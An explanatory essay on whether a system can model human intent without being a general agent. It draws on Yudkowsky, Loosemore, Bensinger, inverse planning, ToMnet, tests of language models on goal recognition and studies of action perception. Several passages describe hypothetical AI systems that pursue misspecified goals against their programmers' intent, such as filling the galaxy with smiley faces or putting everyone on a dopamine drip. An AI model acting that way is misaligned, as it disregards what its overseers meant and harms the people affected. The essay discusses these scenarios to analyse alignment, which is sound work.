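# Can a system model human intent without being a general agent?

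## The claim, its origin and its three parts

Intent modelling is inferring what a person wants, means or is trying to do from their words or behaviour. Suppose somebody in a wheelchair outside a burning building shouts "Get my mother out of that building!" Any firefighter would understand without asking that the speaker wants their mother alive, unhurt and preferably not terrified. A machine that followed only the literal words could drop her from an upstairs window, because the request mentions only her location. The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

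Some writers on AI have claimed that a machine able to close this gap between what people say and what they want would already have to be a general, goal-directed agent. If they are wrong, a machine might work out what people want without pursuing any goals itself. The disagreement is hard to settle as it stands because people have used "understand", "predict" and "agent" to mean different things.

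### The terms

Intent modelling is one use of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these in reasoning. A child who expects her brother to look for his chocolate where he left it, even though somebody has moved it, is tracking his belief, and she needn't know why he wants the chocolate. Reading an intention often requires tracking beliefs too. If the mother had already left by the back door, a listener could make sense of the shout only by realising that the speaker didn't know she had gone.

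A predictor is a system, such as a weather model, that outputs probabilities or likely continuations and has no outcomes to bring about. Prediction is a distinct kind of work because its quality can be checked against what happens, though the scoring takes some care. If an event has probability p, a forecaster announces q, and its score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, its average score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). That is a straight line in q, so the best announcement is 0 or 1, and the forecaster will report an 80% chance as a certainty. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the average is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest exactly when q = p, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

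*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that good predictors with the same information converge on the same answers, because there is only one reality to be right about. Steering, the supplement's word for planning, deciding and acting towards some outcome, does not converge, because skill at steering doesn't determine which outcome to pursue. For example, two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides of a war.

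Under this division, intent modelling looks like prediction, because there is usually a fact about what the speaker wants and a guess can be more or less accurate. But Yudkowsky asks whether the rescue would still be worth it if it meant losing the family dog, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, and a person in a panic may have no settled answer.

A system is goal-directed when its outputs are selected for the outcomes they bring about. Watching a system for a while may not reveal whether it is goal-directed. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two players of noughts and crosses. One runs the minimax algorithm, which looks ahead through the possible games and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row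 loses. The minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player loses to anyone halfway competent. Calling the minimax player goal-directed is therefore a prediction about what it will do in situations that nobody has tried yet.

A reader objected that somebody must have filled in the table with winning in mind. The reply, in the discussion under the essay, was that a goal can pick out a system's behaviour without being inside the system. This matters for machines that learn from people, because a record of purposeful behaviour can contain the results of much planning that the machine never did.

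General agency is the ability to pursue goals by planning and acting across many kinds of situation. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), who propose an AI that would explain and predict without acting, divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system and how far they can affect the world. A military commander in solitary confinement keeps his intelligence and goals but loses most of his affordances. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player and is goal-directed, because it steers each game towards checkmate. It is still nowhere near a general agent, because its only affordances are legal moves and its knowledge is limited to chess.

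### Where the claim came from

The debate began with an example from Yudkowsky, in which a neural network learns to recognise smiling human faces from photographs and then serves as the goal of a very capable AI. Nothing in the photographs rules out tiny molecular smiley faces, so the AI might fill the galaxy with them. Yudkowsky was responding to Bill Hibbard's proposal for superintelligent machines. Hibbard replied in 2006 that the example contradicts itself, because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one.

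Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, expanded this reply into a general charge of incoherence. The title refers to a scenario Gary Marcus described in the *New Yorker*, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore had already argued bluntly online that a machine that could not tell "maximise human pleasure" from the drip would miss most other subtle things about the world too, including which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. He concluded that such a confused machine could never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

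The 2014 paper adds that any intelligent machine will know that its concepts are fuzzy, that its probabilities can be wrong and that limited resources cut its searches short. Suppose its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan results from one of these faults. The disaster goes ahead only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore thinks that reply would be a contradiction, since the machine would know it was fallible but act as though its conclusions were beyond question. He expects a superintelligent system to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.

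The weak point is the word "fault". If a machine whose goal is human pleasure hears that its programmers wanted something else, it learns a fact about its programmers without learning that it was wrong about pleasure. It will count the mismatch as its own error only if it already aims at what the programmers intended.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made this reply in 2013 in "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a superintelligent genie would understand the wisher's values, perhaps better than the wisher does, but that what it did with this knowledge would depend on its utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes. Human programmers would have to write that rule before the genie was intelligent enough to help them. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that "doesn't care" is easy to misread. Bensinger's genie cares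 a great deal about the objective in its code and pursues it exactly, but is indifferent to what the programmers meant by it.

I think-free of sentiment about genies, Loosemore still has something to fall back on.

(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read "Loosemore still has something to fall back on.")

Loosemore blames the disaster scenarios on one type of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI, where a separate module holds explicit goal statements and the system maximises expected utility. In the design he prefers, many weak constraints shape both thinking and motivation, so knowledge of what people meant could directly affect what the system does. He notes that nobody has built a human-level machine of the logical type, whereas about seven billion humans already had minds of the other type. Such designs may tie understanding to motivation, but Loosemore needed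 the tie to hold for any coherent intelligence, not just for some designs.

Loosemore and Bensinger were arguing about whether a powerful machine must understand what people mean. The claim that modelling intent requires general agency is the converse, that a machine which understands what people mean must be powerful. Even if Loosemore is right about every powerful machine, a harmless one could still understand people perfectly well. Bensinger's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because his genie has goals throughout. He separates understanding people from caring about what they want, which leaves open whether a system could understand them without having any goals.

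The inference from understanding to power appears elsewhere in the same circle. In a 2010 discussion, a commenter wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky, whom Barnett quotes, answered "Well said." They were discussing how quickly AI might advance, so the remark is about how close together the two achievements are, not about alignment. Another participant objected that people might once have said the same about playing good chess, and would have been wrong.

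Two years later Yudkowsky gave a reason why language and agency might go together. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested building AI as a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied that getting an AI to understand human language is very hard. Although talking doesn't feel like having a utility function, he said, human brains may well do it by consequential reasoning, which means choosing among options by their expected results. He said his own writing felt deliberate. He added that someone who asks about a plan's effects is really asking about the effects they care about. A tool that proposed a way to get someone's grandmother out of a burning house would have to identify the loss of her music collection as worth mentioning.

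He hedged the remark, and it concerns producing language more than understanding it. A speaker does a little planning when choosing words based on how the listener will interpret them. The listener has to work out why the speaker chose them. That may require reasoning about the speaker's plan, but it isn't obvious that the listener needs a plan too.

In a comment that Barnett reproduces, Bensinger later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match humans in general science. Barnett, who argues from GPT-4 that human values are easier to specify than MIRI had suggested, guesses that expecting this ability to come later implicitly influenced MIRI's thinking. If language understanding arrives only just before general AI, it arrives too late to help make general AI safe.

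None of this is a prediction that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. Yudkowsky denies ever having made one, and Barnett says he isn't accusing MIRI of it. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* objecting to that reading, and the story supports him. It describes an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs and does not take instructions in English. To rescue their mother from a building, the user selects her from a photograph and asks for greater distance between her and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. After the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump has no model of anyone, so these failures aren't misunderstandings. Yudkowsky's point is that a safe goal must contain a great deal of information: "There is no safe wish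 smaller than an entire human morality." The record does show an expectation about timing, and about how much else would come with the understanding of language.

### Knowledge, planning and goals

That bundle contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

The knowledge claim is that reading subtle purposes requires broad knowledge of the world. The burning building example supports it well. To rank the possible rescues, a listener has to know that falls break necks, that burns hurt long after the fire is out, and that most people would save their mother over their dog. Each patch to the wish relies on another such fact. Loosemore and Yudkowsky disagree about nearly everything else, but both treat understanding human wishes as continuous with understanding the world in general. It is less clear how broad the knowledge must be, since a chess coach can read a pupil's plan from the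 position without knowing anything about fires.

The planning claim is that inferring purposes requires working out how goals are reached. Yudkowsky's remark about consequential reasoning suggests it, and *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* contains a broader version about prediction of every kind. The paper argues that very good prediction takes work. Somebody who wants to predict the physical world may have to design experiments, notice halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets, and change course. On this argument, even deciding what to think about next is a sort of steering.

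The magnet example is a fair point about discovering new physics, but it is weaker for a listener at a fire, who can rely on what other people found out long ago. The argument about choosing one's thoughts applies more widely. However, if deciding which step of a computation to run next counts as steering, then a route-finding program steers whenever it picks a road to examine, and the planning claim is true without implying much about agency.

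The goal claim is that a system able to read purposes must pursue goals of its own. It is the strongest of the claims and the one that raises the safety concern. The phrase "of its own" is unclear when a system's purposes come from another agent. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* originally classified a system as not goal-directed if it acts purposefully only because it is looking at another agent. A later comment beneath it drops that label but keeps the distinction. If being goal-directed means selecting outputs for their outcomes, an assistant that carries out its user's wishes is goal-directed, regardless of who supplied the wishes, while a system that only reports those wishes need not be.

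The knowledge claim can be true while the goal claim is false, because the first concerns what information a system holds and the second concerns what selects its outputs. A system could hear the shout and return a probability for each thing the speaker might mean, such as 97% that the speaker wants the mother to come out alive and unhurt. It may need to know about fire, bodies, families and how people speak when they panic to get those probabilities right. That would be enough to make the knowledge claim true. But the system selects the probabilities for their accuracy, and nothing in it favours one outcome for the mother over another.

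Inferring that a system is an agent from how much it knows requires a further premise, that only a goal-directed system could acquire or use so much knowledge. The supplement's argument about experiments is meant to supply that premise, but it would fail for any system that could get the knowledge second-hand.

### What would show that they are separate

"Separable" can mean separable in concept, in construction or in use. In chess, estimating who will win from a given position differs in concept from choosing a move. A programmer can also build the estimator alone, for example to display the odds beside a broadcast game. It will probably estimate better if it searches ahead through possible moves, in which case it plans without playing. But the two abilities may not stay separate in use, because a few lines of code can turn the estimator into a player by trying each legal move, estimating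 the result and playing whichever move scores best.

Evidence for one sense of the claim doesn't necessarily support the others. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* cites, bears on the conceptual sense. Roughly, anything that pursues outcomes without waste behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, and the same probabilities are compatible with any utility function. The supplement also notes that real AI systems don't have a tidy module for each. Showing that intent modelling can be built without agency requires an actual system, and showing that the two stay separate in use requires examining what people connect that system to.

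The usual evidence that two abilities are separate in a mind is a dissociation, a case in which one is present and the other absent. Neuropsychologists are wary of relying on a single dissociation. If a patient with brain damage understands speech but can hardly produce it, speaking may simply be the harder task and so the first to fail when the brain has fewer resources. But if another patient speaks fluently and understands little, difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, which suggests that the abilities depend at least partly on different mechanisms.

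The thesis that modelling intent requires general agency is a claim of necessity, so one clear case of a system that models intent without being a general agent is enough to refute it. A general agent that doesn't model intent would not refute it. Stockfish pursues checkmate without modelling anyone's wishes, and the Outcome Pump brings about whatever its user specifies with no idea why the user wants it. Even if either were a general agent, it would count only against the converse, Loosemore's claim that power requires understanding. The reverse case matters when someone makes the stronger claim that the two abilities rest on different machinery.

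Deciding that a system lacks an ability is the difficult part. A system that can model intent may still fail a test of it because the question was confusing. A system with goals may appear to have none because it has never had the means to pursue them, or because nobody has tested it where pursuing a goal and predicting well would lead to different outputs. It could pass for a predictor, just as Shah's table player seemed goal-directed until the rules changed.

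## How a goal is inferred from behaviour

Inverse planning is the standard mathematical account of how an observer can infer a goal from someone's actions. Ordinary planning finds actions that would achieve a given goal, and inverse planning reverses this by finding the goal that would make the observed actions a sensible plan. The method is a good test of the planning claim because it contains a planner, and anyone can check what that planner does.

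### The calculation

Suppose someone reaches a junction in a corridor, with coffee to the left and a book to the right. Turning left would put them 2 steps from the coffee and 4 from the book. Turning right would reverse these distances. They turn left. How likely is it that they want the coffee?

The observer first needs a rule for how people with a given goal behave. The usual one gives each action a value for each goal (here, minus the number of steps still to go) and makes better actions exponentially more likely:

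P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Researchers call an agent that follows this rule noisily rational. The number β sets how reliably it picks the better option. At β = 0 the walker is equally likely to turn either way, and at high β they almost never take the longer way. With β = 1, someone who wants the coffee turns left with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.88, and someone who wants the book turns left with probability 0.12.

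Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how likely each goal seemed before the walker moved. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the left turn raises the probability of coffee from 50% to 88%. If the observer knows that this person goes for the book three times out of four, the same turn raises it from 25% to 71%.

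Calculating the value of an action requires planning. At a junction the observer can count steps, but in a large building it has to find the best route to every candidate goal from each place the walker's next action could lead. Suppose a closed door lengthens the left-hand route, so that a left turn now leaves the coffee 6 steps away, and nothing else changes. Turning right is now better for both goals, and a left turn is equally unlikely under either, so seeing one leaves the probability of coffee at 50%.

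That holds only if the walker knows about the door. A walker who doesn't know will still turn left for coffee, and the turn is as informative as before. So the observer has to work out the walker's plan from the walker's beliefs, which may differ from the observer's own map. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a general version of this method. It applies the exponential rule to the estimated cost of the best plan from the situation the agent believes it is in, and adds a rule for how that belief changes with what the agent sees. It then inverts the combined model to infer goals and beliefs together.

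### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

So far the observer has known β and taken it to be positive. If β is −1 instead, the walker tends to choose the worse option, and after the same left turn the probability that the goal is coffee is only 12%.

The choice rule depends only on β multiplied by value, and this product stays the same if both change sign, so we can't tell from the walker's behaviour which sign is right. Someone who likes coffee and is fairly good at reaching it will behave exactly like someone who wants to stay as far from coffee as possible but keeps walking towards it by mistake, and watching them at more junctions won't distinguish the two.

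Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a "planner", meaning whatever turns those rewards into behaviour, biases included. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For example, one such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

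Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. On that measure, "likes coffee and walks to it" and "hates coffee and gets everything backwards" are about equally simple, since a couple of minus signs turn one into the other. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing at all and just has these habits. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else.

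A realistic explanation has to contain more. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of those buyers would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture with qualitative support, whereas the sign flip is proved for any reasonable programming language. The sign flip alone is a serious problem, because a machine that got the sign wrong would hide the coffee from a coffee drinker it was trying to help.

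An observer can infer a goal from behaviour only by also making assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* makes one by defining β as greater than zero. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must be making such assumptions too, since they constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree.

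The observer in this result predicts every action perfectly but still can't identify the goal, so predicting behaviour well isn't enough to model intent. Asking the person doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. To infer the goal, the observer needs an assumption about the person being observed. A system can have that assumption built in, or learn it from people's descriptions of one another, without wanting anything itself.

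### Do people's guesses follow the calculation?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared the method with human judgement. Sixteen volunteers watched short films of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals and a wall, which had a gap in some films. The cover story was that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Every film stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

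The researchers compared the average ratings for the 99 films with the predictions of three inverse planning models, which allowed different kinds of goal, and of a simple heuristic that picks whichever object the dot's latest move pointed towards. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 people watched complete journeys and predicted the dot's route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the volunteers' average answers.

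| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There can be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heuristic: latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic does almost as well as the best planning model in the first experiment, scoring 0.96 against 0.97, because the latest move points at the goal on most paths. The difference comes from a small group of films in which the dot walks round the wall although it could have gone through the gap, then makes a move that suits goals A and B equally. The heuristic rates A and B about the same, but the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely, apparently because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. That judgement requires comparing the dot's route with one it didn't take, which a planning model does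 and the heuristic doesn't.

The third experiment distinguishes the models more clearly. When people see a dot repeatedly detour through the same square, they expect it to do so again from a new starting point. Only the model that allows a stop on the way predicts this.

These good fits come from a very simple setting. The volunteers knew that the dots had goals, and in the first two experiments they could see the possible goals. A high correlation also doesn't show that people carry out the model's calculation. Baker and colleagues say that their model fits equally well whether people use a theory of how others plan or use their own planning processes to simulate someone else's.

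The best-fitting value of β for the changing-goal model was 2 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, where the cover story said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. Baker and colleagues suggest that this wording may have led people to expect the aliens to behave more erratically, though the task may just have been harder. If the wording was responsible, people were adjusting the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot be inferred from behaviour.

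### Whose plan is it?

The planning claim is true for this method. It needs a planner to calculate the value of each action, and it uses those values to get the action probabilities for Bayes' rule.

But the planner works on goals that the observer doesn't have. To interpret the left turn, the observer plans a route to the coffee and a route to the book, although it may be unable to walk to either. With fifty candidate goals, it would plan for all fifty, including some that nobody has. The observer then outputs a probability for each goal. The planner searches for actions that lead to outcomes, so it is a goal-directed component of a sort, but Bayes' rule fixes the observer's output, which would be the same whether or not anybody ever reached the coffee.

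This is good evidence that inferring goals and pursuing them are conceptually distinct, and that an engineer can build a system that only infers them. It gives little reassurance about how such a system might be used, because the noisily rational rule already fully specifies how to act on a given goal. An exact inverse planner therefore contains most of an agent, and lacks only a goal of its own and a way to act. If somebody sets the goal to getting coffee, samples actions from the rule and has a robot carry them out, the robot will fetch coffee.

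### Doing without the planner

Running a planner for every candidate goal takes a lot of computation. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic version of this method that solves two planning problems per goal. In general, that makes recognising a goal no easier than planning for it, and no known planning algorithm is fast in every case.

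A recogniser can reduce the computation needed by using landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take. If the goal is to deliver a parcel by truck, loading the parcel is a landmark. The recogniser lists each goal's landmarks in advance, then picks the goal with the largest fraction of its landmarks already observed. On four standard planning domains, with an average of about 14 candidate goals per problem, the true goal was among the method's top picks 44.8% of the time when a tenth of the actions had been observed, and 98.8% of the time when all of them had.

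When it recognises a goal, this program only counts landmarks. Another program has already done the reasoning about means and ends by working out what the landmarks are. Finding them exactly can be as hard as planning, but an approximation that takes little computation is usually good enough. A list of landmarks also contains much less information than a plan, so this recogniser would be harder to turn into an agent than the exact method.

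Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, went further by having a neural network, ToMnet, learn the reasoning through training. ToMnet is trained on the behaviour of many different agents and learns to predict how new ones will act. One part summarises how an agent behaved in the past, another summarises what it has done so far in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what it will do next. ToMnet has no explicit planner and doesn't have to infer the agent's rewards. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that the observer "need not be able to execute the behaviours itself".

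In the ToMnet experiment on goals, agents moved through mazes of 11 by 11 squares containing four objects, and each agent had its own preferences among the objects. After observing an agent's journey through one maze, ToMnet predicted its next step and which object it would take in another. When the researchers limited the network's summary of each agent to two numbers, the summaries grouped by the agents' favourite objects, although the network had not been given this information. In a variant where a fifth of the agents incurred a large penalty for moving, a single journey was often informative. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again.

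A later experiment covered false beliefs. The objects sometimes swapped places where the agent couldn't see them, and ToMnet predicted that the agent would act as if they hadn't moved. A version trained without any swaps showed the same pattern.

In the goal experiment, the planning was done by the agents that ToMnet learned from. They chose their moves by value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best action from every square. ToMnet was therefore trained on the results of a great deal of planning, much as Shah's table-based noughts and crosses player contained the results of someone else's planning.

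Suppose an observer at the junction has no planner, only a record that 88 of the last 100 people who turned left went on to get coffee. It will give the right answer without looking at a map. If the door on the left then closes, this observer will still give 88%, while an observer that plans will drop to 50% at once, provided it knows that the walker has seen the notice. We can therefore find out what a learned system has picked up by changing the situation and checking whether its inferences change correctly.

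ToMnet passes a mild version of this test. In test mazes with new arrangements of walls, it predicted that an agent shut in with one object would take that object, so it had learned something about which objects an agent could reach. But the same generator produced the training and test mazes, and in a simpler experiment with randomly moving agents, a network trained on one population predicted others less well. GRNet, a goal recogniser that Gusmão and colleagues describe, has a similar limit. It is fast and accurate in the domain whose plans it was trained on, but needs new training data for each new domain. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) repeats a broader concern that deep learning systems may solve theory-of-mind tasks by "shortcuts".

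These results count against the planning claim if it means that an observer must run a planner while it watches. They don't rule out the weaker claim that inferring goals in unfamiliar situations requires information about how goals are reached, and that in all these systems this information came from earlier planning by someone or something.

### Language models in the planner's place

Language models are an obvious source of such information because they are trained on people's writing, which often describes what they did and why. Gusmão and colleagues tested four models, without worked examples, on the same planning problems used for the landmark method. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated most likely.

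| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions seen | Correct with all actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |

The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no usable answer. The first column overstates GPT-OSS's lead, because GPT-OSS named almost five goals per problem at that stage, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o started level with the landmark method but gained almost nothing from ten times as much evidence. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it was relying on its prior over which goals are plausible. In terms of Bayes' rule, it had a usable P(goal) but made little use of P(action | goal).

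GPT-OSS did use the evidence. Its written explanations suggest that it often worked out what state the observed actions would produce and checked which goal matched, which takes less work than planning a route to each goal. But the models wrote these explanations after giving their scores, so they are weak evidence of how the models reached those scores. GPT-OSS also generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, against about 900 for GPT-4o, so it could have done a lot of unseen reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the scores don't show the limit of what current models can do.

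Another approach keeps the structure of inverse planning and replaces only the planner, using a language model instead. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the language model proposes a few candidate goals and beliefs, then estimates how likely the observed action would be under each combination. The program uses Bayes' rule to turn these estimates into a probability for each combination. If the result is still too uncertain, the program adds another mental variable or includes earlier parts of the story.

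In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The program has to estimate how likely she is to believe the roses are fresh. Its first model left out her actions and her goal, and put the probability at 50%. The program then added both. Her actions are evidence of her belief because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to start arranging roses she knows are ruined.

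Across five theory-of-mind benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, while GPT-4o, the model it runs on, averaged 63.4% when asked directly. On a benchmark with especially long stories, the scores were 75.5% and 44.0%. GPT-4o apparently applies more of its knowledge of how goals and beliefs lead to actions when it has to consider one hypothesis at a time. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also uses a language model's probabilities for the action given the goal and belief.

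None of these programs calls a planning algorithm to get that probability, so an engineer can build a system that infers goals without supplying a planner. The programs may still involve planning, though, because the language model learned from people who plan, and such models can do some planning internally.

Engineers often build models that infer goals for use in machines that act. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses a ToMnet-style network to predict teammates' goals and behaviour for cooperative agents. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot see the same construction from different sides, and the robot has to infer which structure the person has in mind. A language model predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal and compares the predictions with the person's actual behaviour, without computing a best course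 of action for every goal. The resulting probabilities go to a planning module and a conversation module. Without these two modules, the inference module could still estimate what the person was trying to build, but the robot couldn't use the estimate to help.

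## Do people understand actions by using their own ability to act?

Baker and colleagues' results don't show whether people judge a moving dot's goal by using their own ability to plan or by applying what they know about how agents behave. If people use their own ability to plan, they model intent with the same mechanisms they use to act, and it would be less surprising that some writers expected a mind-reading machine to be an agent.

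### Two accounts of mind-reading

The philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed the first idea into simulation theory. Suppose a friend leaves a party at midnight, unaware that the last train has gone. To predict what she will do, you pretend to believe that the trains are running and to want to get home, then decide what to do. You decide to walk to the station, and you attribute that decision to her. Simulation theorists call this running your decision-making "off-line", because you don't set off for the station yourself. To infer a goal from someone's action, you try different pretend desires until one leads to that action.

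The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended the rival account, theory-theory. It holds that people have a causal theory of minds, with principles such as "seeing something usually leads to believing it" and "people do what they think will get them what they want". People use this theory to understand a friend much as a mechanic uses knowledge of engines to understand a car. Children revise the theory as they learn more. Liu (2021) accepts that such theories develop during childhood, but asks whether infants already share older children's capacity to represent minds or have to build it.

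If simulation theory is right, the planning claim is true of people, and they read others with the same planner they use to run their own lives. The goal claim still doesn't follow, because you only pretended to want to go home. Theory-theory doesn't require observers to use their own planner, but it may require planning of some sort. Observers who assume that people choose sensible means must still know already, or work out, whether walking to the station is sensible at midnight.

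The two accounts predict different mistakes. Someone who simulates other people should automatically expect them to share her own biases, including ones she has never noticed, whereas someone who uses a theory will predict a bias only if the theory includes it.

Most experiments on action understanding test a narrower idea, motor simulation, which says that observers recognise a movement by covertly copying it in their own motor system. The idea became popular after neuroscientists found mirror neurons in macaques. These cells are active both when the monkey acts and when it sees the same action. Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) quote a strong version from Giacomo Rizzolatti's group, that we understand an action when seeing it makes our motor system "resonate". But Pomiechowska and Csibra describe an alternative in which the observer interprets the action first and the motor activity follows.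 Finding motor activity in an observer's brain therefore doesn't show whether it produces the understanding or follows from it. Studying people whose motor system can't copy the movement is a better test.

### People born without arms

People born without arms have no motor commands for hand actions such as strumming a guitar. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with five people whose upper limbs were missing or severely shortened. Despite some variation, they perceived, predicted and understood arm and hand actions as efficiently as the comparison group. People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, unless that position would be awkward for a human body. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign of motor simulation, but the five participants showed it too.

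The same researchers later tested three more people and compared all eight with 27 controls (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*). Participants watched films of an actress miming 20 hand actions without objects. They saw a third of a second of each film, then longer and longer versions, and tried to name the action each time. In a harder test, the films showed only 12 dots of light marking an actor's main joints.

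| Test | Born with missing or shortened arms | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to recognise a mimed hand action (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Arm actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions mimed in full view, out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The people without typical arms and the controls both recognised the mimes after a little under a second of film. When the actions were shown as dots, the people without typical arms did worse than the controls, but only on arm actions. These dot scores exclude one participant who was also born without legs and who did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in full view, nearly everyone recognised them all, so the difficulty came from the dots.

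This result changed the researchers' minds. In 2016, two of the original five participants had done slightly better with arm actions than with other actions in the dot films, relative to the controls, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision alone was enough to understand actions, even with so little to see. When they reanalysed the data, they found that about 30% of people with typical arms would show a larger advantage for arm actions. They now think the visual system normally matches a movement to stored descriptions of familiar actions. If there is no match, they suggest, covertly copying the movement keeps it in memory for longer and lets the observer work out its purpose. They compare this to people with brain damage who can't recognise a letter by sight but can identify it by tracing its shape.

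The participants described as "born without upper limbs" varied more than that phrase suggests. One woman had fully working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders, and several others had some fingers. The participants may also have developed unusually good vision to compensate. Vannuscorps and Caramazza doubt this, partly because such people use the same brain network as everybody else when they recognise actions. But if people can recognise actions by vision alone, copying isn't necessary, even if their vision is unusually good. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* makes this point about people born with facial paralysis, and calls its result an "existence proof" that vision alone can be enough.

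People can also name an action without knowing why someone is doing it. A person miming a guitar might be practising or making fun of a friend. The facial expression study tests something closer to mind-reading, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite other work in which people who couldn't copy a movement still used its fine details to infer the actor's mental state as efficiently as controls.

### When a stroke damages skilled movement

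In limb apraxia, brain damage leaves a person unable to perform skilled gestures, even though they aren't paralysed and understand what they are asked to do. If people recognise gestures by using their ability to make them, patients with apraxia should also have trouble recognising gestures.

Neuropsychologists in Rome and Verona found that stroke patients who had more trouble making gestures also tended to have more trouble judging them. They tested 41 patients, 21 of whom had apraxia. The patients watched 60 short films of an actor making gestures and only had to say whether each gesture was correct. In the incorrect ones, the actor might strum a broom instead of a guitar, or hitch a lift with his little finger. Patients with apraxia averaged 20.5 correct answers out of 30, compared with 27.1 for other patients with damage on the left side of the brain. Across all 41 patients, scores for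 making gestures and for judging them had a correlation of 0.83.

That is a strong correlation, but a stroke can easily damage two separate abilities at once if they depend on neighbouring tissue. Language problems could also contribute to the correlation, because the patients with apraxia understood speech less well too. *A Role for the Action Observation Network in Apraxia After Stroke* reports that damage at several sites in the left hemisphere was associated with poor scores on gesture tasks, but that none of these associations remained significant after adjustment for language problems.

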